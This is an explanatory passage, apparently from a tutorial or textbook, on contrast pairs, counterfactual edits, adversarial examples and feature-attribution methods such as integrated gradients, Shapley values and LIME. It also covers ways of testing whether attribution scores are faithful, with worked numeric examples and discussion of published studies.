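The second-lowest of these consistency scores, 17.3%, came from a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser almost never changed its analysis when the phrase changed. It seems to have had a fixed preference for each combination of words, so it could be right about the first sentence without using the word "commanders". A researcher who looked only for flips would miss this failure, because the two inputs get the same prediction when they should get different ones. Gardner and his co-authors add that contrast sets can reveal a fault but can't prove that there is none, since nobody can write every possible edit.

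*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method that sorts such edits by how they should affect the prediction. Some edits, such as replacing one city with another in a complaint about an airline, should not change it. Others, such as adding "You are lame" to the end, should move it in a known direction. A third kind of test uses short new sentences with obvious answers. In 2019, changing place names altered the predictions of Google's commercial sentiment service in 20.8% of cases and those of Microsoft's in 7%.

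Comparing results on similar tests can narrow down a cause. Microsoft's service failed on 18.8% of sentences such as "The food is not poor", but on 100% of sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", so the problem was evidently not negation in general. It may have been the distance between the negation and the word it reverses, or that "awful" is a stronger word than "poor". Another set of sentences could vary one of these while holding the other fixed. These results are from old systems, but the method works on any model that accepts text.

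*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to arithmetic. It turns 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and fills each template in 50 ways. The new versions required the same reasoning as the originals, but 21 of the 25 models tested scored lower on them on average. Changing numbers lowered accuracy more than changing names. In a separate test, adding one clause that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer cut accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models copied steps from their training data and did not really reason.

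They also pointed to large differences between the 50 sets of 100 questions, such as a gap of more than 12 points between one model's best and worst sets. This is weak evidence, because a model with an independent 80% chance of getting each question right would typically show a gap of about 18 points by chance alone.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with statistics that allow for some templates being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change. They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although the designers had meant to keep the ranges similar. To account for this, they scored each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so that a question containing 10 and 1,000 scores 1 + 3 = 4. When they controlled for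 this score, the change was no longer significant for half of those eight models. Harder arithmetic is enough to explain the change in those cases, without supposing that the models had memorised the originals.

Their result undermines the general conclusion that language models can't reason. But it does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because a comparison with only 100 original questions can easily miss a drop of a few points. They also did not retest the irrelevant clauses, where the reported drops were much larger.

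These models also date from 2024 or earlier. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) still lists extreme sensitivity to phrasing among the failures of state-of-the-art models, but cites GSM-Symbolic as the evidence. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports newer tests on the same 100 problems, with seven kinds of edit at increasing strengths. The stronger models handled most format changes and most rewording that preserved the meaning. They did much worse when an edit made the question's premise impossible and the right response was to decline to answer. A contrast pair from a strong model is now more likely to differ in this way than by a change of name from Sophie to Anna.

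### Edits that mean nothing to people

A person can see and describe all the edits so far, but a search for the smallest change may find one that is too slight to see. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the margin is a weighted sum of them, with weights whose average absolute value is 0.05. Shifting every pixel by 0.01, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative, makes a difference to the picture that nobody would notice. Each shift raises the margin by 0.01 times the absolute value of the weight, so the total change is 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5. That is enough to move the margin from −2.5 to +2.5 and the probability of the first answer from 0.08 to 0.92.

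The direction of each shift matters. If we move each pixel up or down by 0.01 at random, the contributions mostly cancel. With weights all of size 0.05, the typical change is 0.01 × 0.05 × √10,000 = 0.05, a hundred times smaller than when all the contributions have the same sign. Random camera noise is therefore unlikely to explain why two photographs of the same crow get different labels, unless the margin was already close to zero.

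An adversarial example is an input with a small change designed to cause a wrong prediction. Wachter and colleagues regard the smallest such change as a counterfactual "by a different name", since both come from the same kind of search. They suggest that the edited images lie slightly outside the range of real images, and that a good search has to stay within that range as well as close to the original.

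Real networks are not simple weighted sums, and researchers disagree about why they have the same weakness. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), argued that networks behave enough like weighted sums for the calculation above to apply. To test this, they calculated whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error, then changed all the pixels accordingly by a fixed amount in a single step. This made one network misclassify 89.4% of a set of handwritten digits. If the network's output had curved sharply, a single straight step would seldom have worked so well.

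Tanay and Griffin replied in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) that some linear classifiers don't have this weakness, so linearity can't be the whole explanation. The calculation doesn't rule this out, because a change of 5 matters only if ordinary margins are no bigger than that, and adding pixels can increase those margins too.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples arise because images contain faint patterns that people can't see but that help predict the label. In their main experiment, they altered each training image imperceptibly so that an existing network assigned it a randomly chosen label, and then recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the resulting dataset looked full of mistakes, with dogs labelled as cats and ships as frogs.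 A new network trained only on this dataset still classified 63% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing, so the invisible changes must have carried information that also holds for real images.

Nakkiran's reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), describes a way to make adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful. Some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of one network. This limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, but doesn't refute it.

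In a third account, adversarial vulnerability comes from superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has units by letting their representations overlap. Small changes to many overlapping representations might then add up to a large error. Elhage, Hume and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), trained very small networks and found that vulnerability to adversarial changes more than tripled as superposition appeared, but this was only a correlation. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), changed the amount of superposition in small networks and found that this changed their robustness. They also found that training a network to resist adversarial changes altered its superposition, both in small networks and in ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They did not test whether changing superposition affects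 robustness in ResNet18, so it remains unclear whether superposition causes the vulnerability in networks of realistic size.

The three accounts can all be partly right, and each leads to a different next step. If the effect is a sum of thousands of tiny contributions, no short list of pixels will explain it. If it comes from a faint pattern in the data, other networks trained on the same data should respond to the same edit, which we can test. If it comes from overlapping representations, the explanation has to come from the activations.

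Networks can also rely on meaningless parts of ordinary, unaltered images. MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* describes a method, presented by Brandon Carter and colleagues in 2021, that instead covers up more and more of an image for as long as the network stays confident in its label. Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, remained confident when 95% of the image was missing and the rest made no sense to a person. The remaining pixels often came from the border. The researchers call this overinterpretation. Ordinary accuracy tests don't detect it, because the same meaningless signals also predict the labels in the test images.

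The part of an image that remains after we remove the rest may be enough for the prediction without being what produced it on the full image. The network may also respond to the animal in the middle, and either the border or the animal might be enough without the other. To test this, we would cover the border and leave the animal visible. If the prediction stays the same, the border was sufficient but not necessary.

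### When an edit is misleading

An unnatural edit can flip a prediction just because the network wasn't trained on anything like it. A grey square over a bird's beak removes the beak, but it also adds a grey square. A control edit that is just as unnatural but leaves the suspected cause intact, such as the same square over a patch of sky, helps separate these effects. If the square lowers the margin by 3 on the beak and by 2.8 on the sky, most of the effect comes from the square. For text, Ross and colleagues divide another language model's loss on the edited version by its loss on the original, and a ratio close to 1 means that the edit still sounds natural. This helps filter out unnatural edits, but it can't detect a fluent edit that changes the meaning in an unintended way.

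Edits that change two things at once are harder to spot because they seem to change only one. GSM-Symbolic checked for exactly this problem but missed the larger numbers in its questions. Replacing "nursery" with "garage" changes the room, but it may also change the number of tokens, remove any hint of children and make the sentence less common. To find out which change matters, we can write several replacements that share only the property of interest. If "crèche", "playroom" and "children's ward" all raise the margin by about as much as "nursery", while "kitchen", "attic" and "porch" behave like "garage", the presence of children is a much better explanation than anything peculiar to one word.

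Sometimes many different edits of about the same size all flip the prediction. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with human edits on 76 film reviews where both changed the classifier's prediction. On average, MiCE altered only about 30% of the words that people altered. Neither set of edits is wrong, but choosing the one that sounds more sensible would make the explanation a matter of taste. For a contrast pair, it is better to prefer edits made from actual differences between A and B. If several of those work equally well, they may all be acting on a shared property, which we should test on new inputs. They may also have nothing in common and all work only because the margin was small to begin with.

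## Dividing the difference among the parts of the input

In the repair-request example, changing the room and the time raised the margin from −1 to 2, and part of that rise appeared only when both had changed. Attribution methods divide such a difference among the parts of the input by giving each part a score. In most of these methods, the scores must add up to the output for the input we are studying minus the output for a reference input, called the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this property completeness. In our example, the scores would add up to 3.

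Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. The scores can add up to 3 even if the wrong part of the input gets the credit, just as a company's accounts can balance even if someone has charged a cost to the wrong department. The next section discusses whether the right part gets the credit.

### Choosing the baseline

Most attribution tools use a baseline intended to contain no information. Sundararajan and his co-authors recommend a baseline for which the network's output is close to zero, such as a black image, because the scores then divide up nearly the whole prediction. For text, they replace each token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network) with zeros. No real text has all-zero embeddings, but they found that this baseline works well, and suggest that it does because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

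Any part with the same value in the input and the baseline gets a score of zero, even if it matters to the prediction. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a killer whale, whose black skin gets no credit when the baseline is black. Another example is a medical network that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline sets every measurement to zero, a blood sugar of zero gets a score of zero, although it would be fatal.

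Other baselines also have problems. A blurred copy of the image favours fine detail, because blurring hardly changes smooth areas. Random noise matches some pixels by chance, though averaging over many noisy images reduces this. An empty text may still get a definite prediction. For example, if the network gives a blank repair request a margin of −2, the scores for request A explain why it is more urgent than a blank form, not why it is more urgent than a similar request.

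In a contrast pair, we want to compare A with B, so B is the natural baseline. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how much the choice of baseline matters, using a toy model that recommends applicants to a removals firm only if they are male and good at lifting. If we compare a man who lifts well with a man who doesn't, the whole difference in the recommendation is due to lifting, but if we compare the first man with a woman who lifts well, it is all due to sex. Both answers are correct, and if a tool sets the baseline automatically, that setting determines which one we get.

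When B is the baseline, the parts that both inputs share get a score of zero. This is an advantage here, just as oxygen should get no credit for the barn fire. Features found only in B, such as glare on the crow's wing, also affect the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to avoid this because they were explaining a single input, but those features should count when explaining the difference between two inputs.

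Each part of A has to correspond to a part of B. We should therefore align two photographs before scoring their parts, and treat "nursery" and "garage" as one part each, however many tokens they contain.

### Gradients

The gradient is the score that takes the least compute. For each number xᵢ in the input, it gives the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is how fast the output f changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other numbers stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives the slopes for every pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the sizes of these slopes to map the pixels to which a label was most sensitive.

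A slope is a rate, so to divide up the difference in output we multiply the slope for each input by the change in that input, which gives ∂f/∂xᵢ × (Aᵢ − Bᵢ). The result is exact if the network is a weighted sum, as in the example of the 10,000 pixels in the previous section. Real networks are nonlinear, so the slope at one point can be badly misleading. Suppose the output equals x until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at x = 2 is zero, so using that slope attributes none of the rise to x, the only input that changed. This happens often in practice, because when a network already gives a label a probability close to 1, small changes in the input hardly affect the output.

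### Occlusion

Occlusion covers one part of the input and measures how far the output falls, so it doesn't need slopes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. The predicted label stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. In a picture of a car, the strongest group of internal units responded to the lettering on the car, yet the label depended most on the wheel, so a strong internal response is poor evidence of a large effect on the output.

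For a contrast pair, we would cover each part of A with the corresponding part of B instead of a grey square. This is the one-at-a-time edit from the previous section, and it has the same weaknesses. The scores for the room and the time, 2.2 and 2.5, add up to more than 3, and a cause with a back-up gets a score of zero. But every score comes from an actual experiment, and the method needs only one run per part.

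### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and his co-authors deal with misleading slopes by following the slope all the way from the baseline to the input. Their method, integrated gradients, gives part i the score

(Aᵢ − Bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(B + α(A − B))/∂xᵢ dα

The input is B when α is 0, A when α is 1, and a blend of the two in between. The integral is the average slope along this straight path. In practice, a program computes the slope at evenly spaced points and averages the results. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the exact value, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the exact scores add up to f(A) − f(B), so if the computed scores do not, there are too few points.

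As an example, suppose f = x₁·x₂, B is (0, 0) and A is (1, 1). The output rises from 0 at B to 1 at A. The slope for x₁ is x₂, and the slope for x₂ is x₁.

| Where we take the slopes | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At B only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At A only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Along the straight path | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Changing x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Changing x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

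On the straight path, x₁ and x₂ both equal α, so each slope rises steadily from 0 to 1 and averages ½. If we instead change x₁ first, x₂ is still 0, so the output doesn't change and x₁ gets no credit. When we then change x₂, x₁ is already 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. With 20 points on the straight path, taken at the end of each step, the scores are 0.525 each. Their total of 1.05 is 5% too high, and using 100 points reduces the error to 1%.

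All three paths give the correct total, but each divides it differently. The function treats x₁ and x₂ identically, so the uneven scores must come from the path alone. The network processed A and B separately and didn't follow any path between them. A score of ½ therefore doesn't mean that x₁ produced half the output, and resetting either input to 0 would remove all of it.

There are still reasons to prefer the straight path. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same role and the same values. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four new sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of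 methods. These theorems help in choosing a convention, but someone who rejects one of the conditions can reasonably divide the difference another way.

A practical objection is that the straight path passes through strange inputs. The midpoint between two photographs looks like a double exposure, and the midpoint between the embeddings of "nursery" and "garage" may not correspond to any word. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a path that adapts to the network and brings in the least important pixels first. In an example with a flower pot, this path left less noise outside the pot than the straight path did. The resulting picture is easier to read, but the division still depends on the path.

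The same function shows why we shouldn't run a tool on A and B separately with a black baseline and then subtract the scores. Let A be (1, 1), B be (1, 0) and black be (0, 0). With the black baseline, A's scores are ½ and ½ and B's are both 0, so subtracting credits x₁ with half the difference between A and B, even though x₁ is the same in both. With B as the baseline, x₁ correctly gets 0 and x₂ gets 1.

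### Shapley values

Another way to avoid favouring one order is to try them all and take the average. This is the idea behind Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. In the repair-request example there are only two orders in which to copy A's differences into B:

| Order | Credit for the room | Credit for the time |
|---|---|---|
| Room first | 0.5 | 2.5 |
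| Time first | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 1.35 | 1.65 |

The averages add up to 3. Each is the effect of that difference alone in B plus half of the joint effect of 1.7: 0.5 + 0.85 for the room and 0.8 + 0.85 for the time. When there are M parts, let v(S) be the output when the parts in the set S come from A and the rest from B. The score for part i is then

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

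where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't include i. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

The method needs no access to the inside of the network, and every input it tests is made from pieces of A and B. However, an exact calculation takes a lot of computation because it needs an output for every combination of parts. Programs usually sample random orders of the parts instead, with one run per part in each order, so 100 orders of 20 parts take 2,000 runs. Merrick and Taly recommend reporting a confidence interval with these scores, since a different sample would give slightly different ones. For a photograph with 10,000 pixels, a single order would take 10,000 runs, so the parts have to be larger regions.

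Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even when both are calculated exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ the full score of 1 because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number ½ because they average over both orders of changing the numbers, and the output rises only when the second number changes. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective".

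The best-known software for Shapley values is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. In its standard definition, the baseline is the average prediction over a set of data, and the missing parts take values that are likely given the parts already present. Merrick and Taly show that this can give credit to a part of the input that the model ignores. In their data every good lifter is a man, and one of their toy models hires all men and ignores lifting. For a man who lifts well, SHAP gives sex and lifting equal scores of 0.05, because knowing that someone lifts well is enough to know that he is a man.

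Kernel SHAP, a common version that fills in missing parts without regard to the parts that are present, correctly gives lifting zero in this case. But for the model that requires both properties, it gives 0.05 to sex and 0.45 to lifting. The data contain many men who lift poorly and no women who lift well, so the scores reflect how this applicant differs from the other applicants in the data. To explain a contrast pair, we should supply B as the only background example.

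### LIME

LIME approximates the network with a simpler model that is easy to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switch random parts of the input off, record the network's output each time, and fit a weighted sum to the results. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f is the network, g is the weighted sum, and π(z) gives more importance to altered inputs z that are close to the original. At most K parts may have a weight other than zero, so the explanation stays short. These weights are the scores. In one example, a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right on 94% of unseen posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which had nothing to do with either subject.

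For a contrast pair, switching a part off would mean replacing it with B's version. Fitting a weighted sum to the four repair requests, counted equally, gives −1.425 + 1.35 for the room + 1.65 for the time. The weights equal the Shapley values here, but the fit is poor. For the request with A's time and B's room, the weighted sum gives +0.225, or "urgent", while the network's margin is −0.2, or "routine". If π falls so steeply that B hardly counts, the weights approach 2.2 and 2.5, the occlusion scores. Someone who doesn't know how quickly π falls can't tell which of these quantities the weights represent.

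Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no weighted sum will be faithful if the network is highly nonlinear near the input, and suggest measuring how well the sum fits the sampled outputs. The choice of parts can also hide the cause. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", switching regions off will not reveal why, because no single region is responsible. Lundberg and Lee showed that, for any number of parts, a particular choice of π makes the weights equal the Shapley values. This choice, which Kernel SHAP uses, forces the weighted sum to match the network exactly at both the input and the baseline.

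| Method | Scores add up | Typical cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × change | Only for a weighted sum | One backward pass | To shortlist parts of a very long input |
| Occlusion | Only if parts act separately | One run per part | To test a few dozen parts one by one |
| Integrated gradients | Yes, with enough points | 20 to 300 backward passes | For many small parts, with access to the weights |
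| Shapley values | Yes | All combinations, or thousands of sampled runs | For a few parts that act together |
| LIME | Not in general | Hundreds to thousands of runs | For many parts of which few matter |

### Explaining the margin instead of one answer

All these methods need a single number to divide among the parts of the input. Many tools use the logit or probability of the predicted answer, but a part of the input may raise that answer's logit and a competing answer's logit equally, which leaves the difference between them unchanged.

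Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the example "Can you stop the dog from", which a language model continues with "barking". Standard methods often rate the last word, "from", as most important. It calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but that doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". Yin and Neubig instead attribute the difference in the model's scores for "barking" and a rival word to the words of the input. The important word is "dog" when the rival is "crying", and "stop" when the rival is "walking".

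Suppose removing "from" lowers the logit of "barking" by 3.0 and that of "crying" by 2.9, while removing "dog" lowers them by 1.5 and 0.2. For the "barking" logit alone, "from" is twice as important as "dog". The ranking reverses for the margin between the two logits, where "from" scores 0.1 and "dog" scores 1.3.

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". Grammar determines which earlier word should decide between the two endings, here "teenagers", so they could check whether that word got a high score. They used 12 kinds of grammatical contrast and two models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which are small by current standards. Overall, the scores for the margin agreed with the grammar better than the scores for one answer, which did not always beat random numbers.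 In most cases, the advantage grew with the distance between the deciding word and the prediction.

This test assumes that the models used the word that grammar requires. A model could also choose "themselves" because of "Many" or "were", and a method that correctly reported this would score lower. The agreement is encouraging, but we can't tell from it whether a method is better or just happens to match our expectations.

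They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, and collected 4,000 guesses in all. The students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient scores and 65.6% with gradient scores for the margin. With occlusion scores, they were right 63.1% of the time when the scores were for one answer and 64.6% when they were for the margin. These gains are small. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, the students' accuracy with either kind of margin score was 52.3%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. This is a serious weakness because explaining errors is the main reason for studying contrast pairs.

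In another experiment, Yin and Neubig looked at cases where GPT-2 had produced a pronoun of the wrong gender. The scores often pointed to a gender-neutral name, or to a name or pronoun of the opposite gender. This finding is more useful because, given a new error of this kind, we could replace the name and see whether the pronoun changes.

Choosing a rival answer is separate from choosing a baseline. Miller distinguishes the question "Why this word rather than that one?", which we address by choosing a rival, from "Why here but not there?", which we address by choosing a baseline. A contrast pair needs both, so we divide the margin on A minus the margin on B. The 3 in the repair-request example is already a difference of this kind.

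### Long prompts and long answers

Current language models often receive prompts of many thousands of tokens, and scoring every token would take a lot of computation and give a result that is hard to read. Removing a single token tends to leave broken text, and the model can often guess the missing token from its neighbours. It is usually better to score sentences or whole documents first, and then score smaller pieces within the ones that matter. With integrated gradients, we can add up the scores of the tokens in a sentence to get a score for the sentence. We can't do this with occlusion scores, because the tokens may act together or carry the same information, so we have to remove the whole sentence and measure the effect.

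When the answer is longer than one token, we can use the logarithm of its probability. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, so the logarithms add up:

log p(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

For a contrast pair, we keep the wording of both answers fixed and take log p(answer A) − log p(answer B) as the margin. If each answer is one token, this equals the logit margin. One run over the prompt and an answer gives the probability of every token in that answer, so the model doesn't have to generate any text. If the answers are long but differ in only one fact, it is better to count only the tokens that state the fact, since most of the others follow from grammar and would add noise.

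Context attribution uses these scores to find which passages in the prompt an answer depended on, for example when a search tool has supplied 20 documents. One approach applies LIME to sentences. It removes a random half of them, measures the probability of the original answer, repeats this perhaps 100 times and fits a weighted sum with few non-zero weights to the results. This works if only a few sentences matter. The table gives the cost for a prompt of 10,000 tokens in 400 sentences, assuming a price of $3 per million input tokens. It counts every run as full length, which overstates the cost of the random removals.

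| What we remove | Runs | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token in turn | 10,000 | 100 million | $300 |
| Each sentence in turn | 400 | 4 million | $12 |
| Random sets of sentences | 100 | 1 million | $3 |
| Each of 20 documents, then each of the 20 sentences in one of them | 40 | 0.4 million | $1.20 |

The method that needs the least computation is also the most prone to error. If two documents state the same fact, removing only one changes nothing, and the search may continue in the wrong document. Random removal sometimes takes out both, which lowers the probability of the answer, but a weighted sum can't show that either document alone was enough. We would have to remove the suspected pair together to confirm it. A passage that supports the answer can also score zero because the model had already learned the fact in training.

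Access to the model limits the choice of method. Integrated gradients requires the weights. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computing as a forward one, so using 100 points takes about as much as 300 ordinary runs. Commercial services generally don't provide gradients, and many don't report the probability of an answer that the user supplies. Users can still estimate that probability by counting answers over many runs, but this multiplies the computing listed in the table.

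Measuring a sentence's effect by removing it from the prompt is harder when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. If we keep the original reasoning, it may repeat the removed fact, and the sentence will seem irrelevant. If we let the model reason again without the sentence, the score includes the sentence's effect on the reasoning but varies from run to run. For a contrast pair, letting the model reason again is closer to the original question, since the model reasoned separately about A and B.

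When there are many prompts to explain, predicting the effect of a removal may take less compute than measuring it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, remove parts of prompts, such as a hint that the answer is B, and record how the model's answers change. They then train a second copy of the model to predict whether a given removal would change the answer, and what the new answer would be. They report that tens of thousands of training examples are enough for non-trivial predictions about new cases, and that a copy of the same model generally predicts better than a different model, even a more capable one.

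Once trained, such a model can predict the effects of many removals without rerunning the original model on each shortened prompt. For a single contrast pair, training it would take far more computation than it would save. Its predictions can also be wrong, so before relying on one we should make the removal and run the original model once.

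## Testing whether attribution scores can be trusted

Some evaluations check whether attribution scores add up to the right total, but methods with completeness pass this check trivially, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. We also can't compare the scores with the correct ones, because nobody knows the correct scores for a real network. Researchers therefore test indirectly whether scores are faithful, meaning that they match what produced the output. They randomise the network, remove the parts with high scores, compare several methods, or plant a flaw to see whether anyone finds it.

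### Step 1: Randomise the weights

If attribution scores depend on what a network has learned, they should change when we erase what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputed the saliency map (a picture of the scores) after each layer. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images, so their maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

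The maps from ordinary gradients changed, as they should, and so did those from GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using slopes in a late layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Its crisp outlines resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a neural network. Someone debugging a classifier could find such a map convincing even if the classifier had learned nothing.

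Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In the map for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after several groups of layers were randomized, but the signs of the scores were scrambled. When Adebayo and colleagues included the signs in the comparison, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The shape survives because the method multiplies slopes by the difference between the input and the baseline. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that this kind of multiplication copies the input's structure into the map whatever the weights are. For example, with a black baseline, the map for a white digit on black is shaped like the digit, whatever network produces it.

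When B is the baseline in a contrast pair, the map can highlight only the areas where A and B differ, and a network with random weights would highlight them too. We should therefore compare the signs and ranking of the scores in those areas between the trained network and randomised copies of it. If ten copies give roughly the same signs and ranking as the trained network, the scores don't depend on what the network learned, and we should discard them.

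Yona and Greenfeld object that the task, rather than the method, may cause the similar maps. If a picture contains only a digit, a trained network's map should highlight the digit, and an untrained network's map may highlight it too. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), they built tasks for which they knew the correct map. In one, each picture combined a photograph of an object from one group, such as an espresso, with a photograph of an object from another group, such as a baboon, and only the first object determined the label. Guided backpropagation had failed the original check but passed this one. In their examples, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one.

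Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) add in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a method can pass by being noisy. A standard measure for comparing the two maps, structural similarity, is close to zero for two patterns of random speckle, so a method that produced only speckle would get an excellent result. They also show that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers don't respond to a lake's surface, the later layers can't use it, whether their weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should give the lake a low score both times.

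Binder and colleagues also compared the scores with the effect of covering parts of the image with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation did better than ordinary gradients and integrated gradients on this test, though it had done worse than them on the randomisation check. So when a method fails the randomisation check, we should look more closely at the method and the task. Passing only rules out scores that ignore the weights. Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that the results for images don't carry over directly to text, so we should rerun the check on the kind of network we are studying.

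### Step 2: Remove the parts with high scores

Removing a part with a high score should change the output more than removing a part with a low score. Researchers measure this with comprehensiveness, which is how far the output falls when we remove the highest-scoring parts, and sufficiency, which is how close the output stays to its original value when we keep only those parts. The scores fail this test if removing the same number of randomly chosen parts has just as large an effect.

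However, a damaged input may confuse the network no matter which part we remove. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, the accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained new networks on photographs with the same kind of damage, accuracy was 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the original classifier had failed largely because it had never seen pictures like these.

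Hooker and colleagues' method, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every image, trains new networks on the result and measures their accuracy. Lower accuracy indicates better scores. To show why retraining matters, they made a dataset of 16 features, only four of which were informative, and ranked the features from worst to best. Without retraining, deleting features in this order quickly lowered accuracy, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until the 12 useless features were gone.

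On three large sets of photographs, ordinary gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were all worse than random choice at picking which pixels to delete. Two methods did much better. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of each image, then one averages the squares of those gradients and the other takes their variance.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, question what these rankings mean. They ran ROAR on photographs of birds with two ways of deleting pixels that ignore the network entirely:

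| Share of pixels deleted | Accuracy with scattered pixels deleted | Accuracy with one random rectangle deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Scattered gaps do less harm, probably because the surrounding pixels contain much the same information. ROAR therefore gives better scores to maps that mark large, connected areas. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. With ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such distortions, blurring improved the result in 78 of 81. The advantage of marking connected areas may partly explain why the two methods that use noisy copies did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects.

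Retraining also tests a different network from the one we want to explain. Suppose the label always equals the first of two pixels and the second is random. A map that always marks the first pixel will get the best possible ROAR result, even if the network we are explaining relies on the second. Song and colleagues use a similar example to prove that a map's ROAR result can improve even as the map loses all its information about the network.

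For a contrast pair, it is better to keep the original network and make the edits more natural by replacing parts of A with the corresponding parts of B. Suppose there are 20 differences, and replacing the three with the highest scores lowers the margin by 3.1. The scores are informative if replacing three random differences lowers it by 0.4 on average, but not if the average is 2.9.

### Removal tests on language models

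Removing a sentence from a language model's prompt may change the output little because the model already learned the same facts in training. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports this problem in tests on short biographies, where removing high-scoring sentences had a limited effect for every attribution method tested.

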